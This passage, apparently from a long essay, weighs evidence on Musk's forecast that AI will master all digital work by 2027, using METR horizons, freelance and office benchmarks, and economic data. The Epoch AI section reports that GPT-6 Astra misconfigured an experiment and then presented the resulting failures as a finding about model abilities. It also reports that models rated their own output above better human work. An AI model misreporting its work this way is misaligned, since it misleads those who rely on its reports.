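A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always solves with tasks that it never solves. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more generally. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Giving an agent ten more attempts will therefore help less than it would if the attempts were independent.

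People also confuse a long task with a large amount of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Similarly, many copies of Claude could translate separate files at once, which helps explain how Claude could rewrite Bun in the same year that METR was measuring horizons in hours.

### From an hour to a working week

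When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models was about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months. In early 2026 METR enlarged the task set for Time Horizon 1.1. It now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people had been timed on only five of them. On this set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve.

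The enlarged set of tasks was too easy within weeks. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat too high because of a mistake in the statistical method. In early March METR corrected it to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide is a sign that the test has nearly run out of tasks the model can't do. Understanding AI, a newsletter, pointed out that this left no way to tell whether AI's apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

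In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, that already seemed much too low to her (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she had expected software agents to improve at close to their long-run rate, and they were improving faster.

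### The update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results on public models' abilities relevant to AI research on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

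The most quoted figures come from the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both numbers are rounded and second-hand, and "can finish" doesn't specify a success rate. It is reasonable to read them as a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, since METR usually reports the 50% horizon, but any calculation based on them depends on that reading being correct.

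AI did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. None was considered useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, though METR's own verdict may have been a little milder. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of fast AI timelines, welcomed these tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

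Two tasks can't represent everything that needs judgement. The evaluation task is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, because METR's researchers might reject most designs by outside experts too. The philosophical task is clearer, since people took part and did better. Judging an argument is digital work, and it is fairly central to what academics, editors and lawyers do. So in November 2026 people were still ahead on at least one digital task of some importance that took them less than a week.

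Newsroom America links the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and so works best where a computer can check the answer. If that is right, a model's ability to complete longer checkable tasks is weak evidence that its judgement is improving at the same rate.

### What the trend implies for 31 December 2027

Musk's deadline is 406 days after METR's update. If the horizon starts at one 40-hour week and doubles every d days, it reaches 2^(406/d) weeks by the deadline. The table applies this formula to the reported doubling time and to the three that METR calculated for Time Horizon 1.1. The last column uses the illustrative slope of 0.6.

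| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Doublings by the deadline | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 4.6 | About 24 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal | 3.7 | About 13 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 3.1 | About 9 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 2.1 | About 4 weeks | 0.8 weeks |

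The middle rows seem the best guide, because the 196-day figure includes years when progress was clearly slower and the 89-day figure is based on fewer models. The starting point matters as much as the pace. METR's confidence intervals have often spanned a factor of two in each direction, and that alone would turn 13 weeks into a range of 6½ to 26 weeks.

The starting date is uncertain too. METR plots each model by its release date, so the doublings should be counted from the release of the first model with a one-week horizon. If that was two months before the update, there is time for 4.3 doublings instead of 3.7, and the projected horizon rises from 13 weeks to 19.

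The trend is also not guaranteed to continue. The electricity shortage that Musk expects could slow the training of new models. But AI now speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, and Cotra assumed too little progress. A range from four weeks to six months is about as precise an estimate as one can justify.

Even a six-month task is shorter than many digital projects. People spend years on an operating system or a large computer game. Teams can divide some of that work into shorter tasks, but someone has to decide how to divide it and make the parts fit together. METR's measure doesn't cover how well AI would do that.

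### How fragile are the figures?

The most surprising weakness is that a model's estimated horizon can fall when it does better on very easy tasks. METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made METR's fitted curve shallower, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, as one would expect of a better model.

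METR tried several other curves that seemed just as reasonable, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks cut the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to just over seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate.

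Human times are also noisy. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest will tend to be ones whose length was overestimated, so the best models' horizons are probably too high. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything between 0 and 60%.

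*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. If one engineer finishes a task in three hours and two others give up, the recorded time is three hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

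The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same, and so does the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible exception. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, its time estimates for long tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows.

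METR's published figures also allow a rough check on the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and going from its 12 hours to 40 hours in November takes 1.7 doublings in nine months, or one every five months, which is noticeably slower. But one of METR's corrections for noisy human times put Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes, and reaching 40 hours from there takes 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. Both results are weak evidence because the two task sets differ, but the reported pace isn't implausible.

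### Whether equal jumps are equally hard

Nguyen and Fithian raise a deeper problem in their October 2026 re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

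So AI improved much less when the best horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 than when it went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The re-analysis's model predicted held-out results better than the standard model on all twelve measures used. The change mostly affects estimates for models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the re-analysis's curve and METR's nearly coincide, so the re-analysis gives no reason to reject recent estimates.

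It does give a reason to distrust the extrapolation to 2027. The tasks studied took 30 hours at most, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If month-long projects are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, perhaps because both mostly require keeping good notes, a small improvement could lengthen the horizon from one week to several. But if long projects depend on early design decisions that are hard to reverse, the horizon could stop growing even as the models improved.

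Timing such long tasks is also expensive. If four engineers each spent 13 weeks on a task, METR would have to pay for a year of work to time it. METR will probably have to rely on estimates for most tasks of that length, as it already did for 26 of its 31 longest tasks in early 2026.

### Other kinds of digital work

METR doesn't present the horizon as a measure of all office work. METR (2026) found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at interpreting what they saw. Visual computer use means operating programs through the screen, as an office worker does. If that gap remained, a 13-week horizon in software would go with one of only 5 to 13 hours in visual computer use. The comparison used older models, so the gap may have narrowed. (METR also put Claude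 Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes, though Musk's forecast doesn't cover coffee.)

In some kinds of work, a task's length may not predict whether AI can complete it. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. Nguyen and Fithian cite another 2026 study, of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which how long a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI's success. One can still calculate a horizon for such work, but an employer couldn't use it to decide which tasks to give to an AI.

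Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. They come with full instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer. An employee who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task in 30 minutes. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

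### Endurance and superiority

A horizon measures how long a task can get before an agent starts failing too often, not whether the agent is better than people. Stockfish is superhuman at chess, though a game lasts a few hours at most. An AI could complete year-long programming projects and still write slower, clumsier programs than a first-rate engineer. METR's scoring wouldn't show the difference, because a brilliant solution and a barely adequate one both count as a pass.

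The times also come from good professionals working on unfamiliar tasks, not from the best in the world. Even a perfect score on every task would therefore support only the professional reading of Musk's forecast, and only in software. His comparison with Stockfish requires AI to beat the programmers who win contests and design major systems, and METR's measure doesn't compare AI with them.

Task length can still provide strong evidence against Musk's forecast. An AI that no programmer could compete with should be able to complete almost any well-specified project that a programmer can. METR would find few tasks that such an AI failed, so it would struggle to put an upper limit on the AI's horizon. If METR can measure a horizon precisely, even one of 13 weeks, then people have finished many projects of that length that the AI usually can't.

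Before counting those failures against Musk, METR would need to know how often people fail at the same projects. Suppose that an AI completes half of a set of 13-week projects. If experienced engineers working alone complete 80% of them, the AI is behind and Musk is wrong about software, but if they complete only 40%, the AI is more reliable, whatever its horizon. METR could publish this comparison for its long tasks by counting people's failures as well as timing their successes, which would help more in judging the forecast than another point on the chart.

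A horizon too long to measure would be weaker evidence in Musk's favour, because it can also mean that the tasks are too easy, as it did in early 2026. A stalled horizon would be much easier to interpret. If METR's tests of the models available at the end of 2027 showed them still failing half of the week-long tasks that engineers with five years' experience complete reliably, Musk would be wrong about software, where he was most confident. That would be true whether the models had stopped improving or the longer tasks had proved unexpectedly hard.

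## Can AI complete whole paid projects without help?

METR's software tasks come with full instructions, and a program usually checks whether the result passes. Paid projects tend to be messier. The client's brief may leave out some of what she wants, she may send dozens of files with conflicting information, and she may change her mind when she sees a draft. She then decides whether to accept the work, and can reject it for a fault she never thought to mention.

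Test results depend heavily on how much of the messiness of real projects the test includes. On self-contained office tasks, experts have rated the best AI's work at least as good as a professional's about three times in four. On real freelance projects, the best model in mid-2026 met that standard about one time in six. In November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees on any task.

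Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that supplies data to AI developers, includes an example of an incomplete brief. A woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether it would be better for tax to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her, as a good accountant would have without being asked, that a sale delayed past about the end of August 2027 would no longer meet the rule.

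### Office tasks from 44 occupations

For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI picked the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, then the best-paid, mainly digital occupations in each. This gave 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks, most of which call for a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report in *GDPVAL* that the professionals whose work the tasks represent had 14 years' experience on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by AI and one by a professional, and chooses one or calls a tie.

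Progress has been fast. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reported that GPT-4o, from 2024, won or tied only 13.7% of its comparisons. By December 2025 the figure for GPT-5.2 was 70.9%, which Arora (2025) examined with sample tasks in *GDPVAL*. OpenAI's updated results put the top model at roughly 74%. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run newer models on GDPval tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. Turn counts are a useful measure of efficiency, but they don't compare either model with a person.

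These scores overstate AI's performance because they count ties as successes. If two sides are equally good and 20% of comparisons are ties, each side wins 40% and so scores 60%. A score of 50% would then mean that AI was behind. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless at least 41.8% were ties. AI was probably ahead of experienced professionals on this kind of task a year ago.

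In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say OpenAI was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark of 206 tasks leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields where a better model is worth paying for, such as chip design and quantitative trading. That makes sense for someone deciding which model to buy, but OpenAI's broader choice is better for judging a forecast about "anything digital", because AI could be superb at chip design and still do an estate agent's paperwork badly.

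### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients had commissioned in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief and a price. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

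Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total for all projects at more than 6,000 hours and $140,000. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and cost about $600, much more than the median project, and the freelancers earned roughly $24 an hour. They were working professionals, but at that rate few can have been among the best in the world.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version at least as good. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports rates of 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5.

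Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 16.1%, a difference of about one project.) Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and the models that have replaced it would presumably do better.

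The failures are often visible only to someone who opens the files. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was bare and malformed.

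### Work from Epoch AI's own office

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October trial in which Epoch AI gave AI models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help. Epoch AI scored the results against the criteria it applies to its employees' work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

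Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to replacing anyone.

GPT-6 Astra made the most instructive mistake when, in a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style, but it put so much into a graph that readers would have struggled to follow it. A staff designer with the same assignment drew a simple chart.

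In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

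The result "none on any task" understates what AI can do. Before the October results, Epoch AI had removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them, AI will always fail most of what is left. The standard is also the one Epoch AI wants its employees to meet, and their first drafts may not always meet it. Grading some of those drafts alongside the AI's, with the names removed, would show how far behind AI is. Eleven tasks at one research organization can't represent office work in general.

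### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons on GDPval but matched the professional on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. This gap needs explaining because both tests use human judges and professionals' work, and both count a tie as a success.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can do some coding in minutes that would take a person hours. This is another reason not to apply METR's time horizons outside software. It is also evidence against a natural explanation for the low success rate on whole projects, which is that a project is a chain of tasks that all have to be right. If an AI matches a professional on each part with probability 0.709, it completes an eleven-part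 project with probability 0.709^11, or about 2.3%. That fits the observed rate, but the explanation also predicts that AI should do worse on longer projects.

The type of work seems to matter more. GDPval's tasks mostly require text and tables, which language models produce directly. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate 3D, video or audio software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. Clients also apply a stricter standard when they need every file to work. An architect can't use a floor plan with the wrong dimensions, even if the pictures are good, whereas an expert comparing two reports may prefer one despite a weak paragraph. Epoch AI is stricter still, because it expects employees to meet every criterion, including some that depend on its own style.

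None of the three tests covers a whole project. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do an entire job. OpenAI has said it plans tests with more interaction.

A newer benchmark does include changing duties. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked simulated nine-hour days and had to follow an organization's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the others completed fewer than 20%. If the days were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a workweek about 16% of the time.

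### Cotra's ten forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 cover some projects that no benchmark includes. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she named two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier task in each field by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She scored all ten in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

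| Field | Easier task (80%) | August verdict | Harder task (20%) | August verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a party for about 20 children | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
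| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an original game as good as an admired one | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

Her odds imply that AI should manage about five of the ten by 31 December, since 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5. By mid-August it had managed three or four, with more than four months left. AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, even before the Riemann proof, and a bit ahead in games. It was roughly on schedule in video and logistics. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

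The doubt about the mathematics paper also came up with the Riemann proof. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves.

There is much less evidence for the logistics verdicts. Nobody seems to have carefully tested whether AI can organize a children's party or a wedding. Cotra thinks AI has every ability that a children's party needs, but she couldn't find an example of AI organizing one from start to finish, and setting up the software might be more trouble than the party is worth. She is more confident that AI can't plan a wedding, because a company could make money from a working AI wedding planner and she would have heard of it. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a measured failure. She expects poor reliability and judgement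 to cause serious problems in a project of that size.

In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest level of the sequel to the card game Slay the Spire, compared with about 95% for top players. Six months earlier, the best models struggled to beat even the original game at its easiest level, where Astra now wins 98% of the time.

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and sometimes overruled them. She also warns that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Most clients don't choose projects for that reason.

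### Missing tools or missing judgement?

If better software and instructions would fix these failures, companies could fix them well before the end of 2027. The Remote Labor Index provides the best evidence that they would. For its latest results, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center says the reviewer improved the results. But the models and the set-up had both changed, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. Running an older model such as Opus 4.6 in the new set-up would help to separate the two effects.

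Agents are also getting better at operating ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

But an automatic reviewer helps only if it can recognize bad work. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge adjusted to match their verdicts on older models. The judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. The Center blames weak computer use, since a judge that can't open a 3D project properly won't notice a faked picture. If that's right, the problem should shrink as computer use improves. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work is more worrying, because it suggests they sometimes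 misjudge quality even when they can see both versions.

The best evidence for a deeper limit comes from a complete research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. This is one comparison with one paper, which was presumably good enough to be worth copying, so many human researchers would also have fallen short. But a shortage of tools doesn't seem to explain the result, and it doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setting for a discovery.

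One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to see what it takes to correct them. Suppose the tax agent would have mentioned the August 2027 deadline if its standing instructions had included "warn clients about anything that could go wrong with their plan". Then the failure was a gap in the set-up, because someone can write that sentence once, before any client appears. But if the agent finds the deadline only when an accountant tells it to check the residence rule, the accountant has supplied the judgement. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe, which would also make them harder to fix with an instruction.

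Still, a failure of judgement needn't be permanent. The leading Claude model's average rose from 65% to 82% between Epoch AI's October and November results. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but a new model seems to have brought an improvement within weeks that better instructions might not have. It would be rash to assume that any particular fault in today's models will last until December 2027.

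### Scores that the professional reading would require

Under the professional reading of Musk's forecast, AI has to beat qualified professionals at nearly every kind of paid digital work, so a high average isn't enough. GDPval has 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations. If judges had to pick a winner every time, an AI that was no better than the professionals would win 21 or more of the 30 only about 2% of the time. A reasonable requirement would be at least 21 wins in each of 40 occupations. An AI with an 80% chance of winning each comparison would, on average, reach 21 wins in about 41 occupations.

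An automation rate of 100% would be too strict a standard for the freelance projects. If 10% of comparisons were ties, a second freelancer exactly as good as the first would match or beat the original work 55% of the time. An automation rate of 70% would then mean that AI won 60% of the comparisons and lost 30%, which is a clear lead. AI would also need to lead in nearly all of the 23 fields. The present index has only about ten projects per field, which is too few to show that. Raising this to 30 per field would bring the total to 690.

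AI could plausibly get that far. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in the eight months between the first results and Fable 5's. If they kept rising at that pace for the eighteen months from June 2026, the automation rate would be about 94% at the end of 2027. At half the pace, it would be about 64%, and if the rate instead rose by the same number of percentage points every month, it would be about 46%. These estimates differ so much because they rely on only two data points, and the projects that AI completed first were presumably the easiest.

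Epoch AI's results would also have to be very different. AI would need to meet the employee standard on nearly every task at the first attempt, including tasks Epoch AI adds later, and do equally well at a few dozen other employers, such as an accountancy firm, a newspaper and an insurance company. Projects with real clients should let the client and the AI ask each other questions and allow the usual revisions. A client who says she dislikes the colours, or now wants online booking as well, gives an AI no more help than she would give a freelancer.

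## What would jobs, prices and productivity show?

If AI could do most paid digital work better than professionals, employers would probably hire fewer people to do it, fees would fall and output per hour of work would rise. Governments and researchers already measure most of this. Musk predicted only what AI "will be able to" do, so weak economic effects by the end of 2027 wouldn't refute him, though very strong ones would count in his favour.

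Suppose someone gives Musk's forecast a 10% chance and thinks weak economic figures for 2027 are 90% likely if he is right and 98% likely if he is wrong. Weak figures should then lower her estimate only to 9.3%. Strong figures, which she thinks are 10% likely if he is right and 2% likely if he is wrong, should raise it to 36%. These probabilities are invented, but anyone who expects the economy to react slowly will get a similar result.

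In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI had so far had small and somewhat mixed effects on jobs and a small effect on productivity. They did most of the analysis in June 2026.

### Musk's own figures for growth

In his G20 talk on 1 September, Musk forecast that AI would make the world economy 20 to 30% larger, adding $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk States Artificial Intelligence Will Be 'Stockfish-Level' Good Making Competition Impossible* (2026) gives the same dollar range. Neither report gives a date for the increase. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so the dollar figures are about 17 to 25% of current output, slightly less than his percentages.

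Musk gave no date, and the growth required depends greatly on which date he meant. If he meant the end of 2027, AI would have to add about 15 to 22% a year to world output, which has no precedent. Over ten years, it would have to add 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points to annual growth, which would still be remarkable but is compatible with very little happening by 2027. So these figures can't be used to test the August forecast.

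Musk also told the G20 that AI was already raising productivity. Marcus replied the next day that the global economy had "scarcely budged" from AI's contributions. The official figures are closer to Marcus's view, but they are much stronger evidence against Musk's claims about growth than against his claim about what AI will be able to do.

### Why the economy could lag behind the technology

If a company releases an AI in November 2027 that is better than any accountant, a furniture maker with 80 employees may not hear about it until January. Its finance director will probably want to try the AI on last year's accounts before trusting it with this year's, and the contract with the present accountants may run until 2029. If the law requires a licensed person to sign the accounts, the furniture maker still has to pay one, who may insist on checking everything.

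There may also be too few chips. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres has driven up the prices of their components, such as memory chips. If computing power remains scarce, companies will first use the best models where they earn the most, and the furniture maker may have to wait or use a weaker one. The electricity shortage that Musk expects would have the same effect.

Businesses can also adopt AI without changing much. Banque de France's *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in early 2026. Most of them mainly used general-purpose tools, often in administration and sales, and the productivity gains were still limited.

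Computers took a long time to affect productivity too. According to Fortune (2026), huge investments in information technology between the 1970s and the 1990s did not make the economy more efficient until later. Federal Reserve researchers quoted in the article warn that the start of a long period of high growth is "usually only obvious with the benefit of some hindsight". This is a good reason not to read much into weak figures for 2027, but it isn't evidence that strong ones will follow, because a technology with little to offer would also produce weak figures at first.

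### How much could show by the end of 2027?

A rough formula for the gain in productivity is

gain = s × c × a

where s is digital work's share of the value of output, c is the share of its cost that AI saves and a is the share of digital work that people hand over to AI. If s is 30%, c is 50% and a is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%.

A share of 30% is reasonable for the United States. Dingel and Neiman estimated that jobs that people can do at home accounted for 46% of US wages, and labour receives roughly 60% of the value of output, so wages for these jobs are about 28% of output. The saving of 50% is a guess. An AI that did the work for almost nothing would save far more, but companies would still have to pay for checking, software and the people who decide what work should be done.

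The table keeps s and c fixed and varies adoption.

| Share of digital work handed to AI | Gain in productivity |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.75% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 15% |

Adoption (a) in this formula is much lower than the share of firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. If these firms gave AI a tenth of their digital work, a would be about 3.2% and the gain just under 0.5%. Raising that tenth to a fifth during 2027 would add about another half a percentage point, even if the AI were superhuman.

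An effect of half a point would be very hard to see. In the four quarters to mid-2026, the annualized growth of labour productivity in US business ranged from 0.08% to 4.55%, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*. Musk's deadline is the last day of 2027, but AI would have to become superhuman early in the year to have much effect on that year's figures.

The formula also helps in judging his growth forecast. If digital work has a 30% share, handing all of it to AI and saving two-thirds of its cost would make the economy 20% more productive. A 30% gain would require digital work to become free. The gain could be larger if AI made discoveries that improved factories and farms, or if people bought much more digital work once it was cheap. The formula counts neither effect. Robots could also add to the gain, though their work isn't digital.

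### Businesses and workers that use AI

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share had reached a quarter by December 2026, according to Census figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

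Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). It now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes using a chatbot to write job advertisements. Anyone who compares 2027 with early 2025 will therefore overestimate the growth in AI use.

Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the roughly 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work that November. Both figures can be right, because a plumber who works alone and a bank with 200,000 employees each count as one firm, and some employees use AI without their employer knowing. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16%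 used it daily.

None of these surveys measures whether AI does better work than people. An employee who uses AI to shorten an email counts as a user, and so does a company that uses AI for all its accounting. If AI replaced the accounting staff, they would also drop out of Gallup's sample of employees, so a survey of workers could miss the change Musk predicts.

Businesses in the Census survey also report whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which gives an early indication of how 2027 will turn out. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis checked these expectations in a paper described by TechInformed. In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, and it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by then. If expectations remain as accurate as they were in late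 2025, those reported in June 2027 will be a fair guide to AI use at the end of the year.

### Young people's jobs

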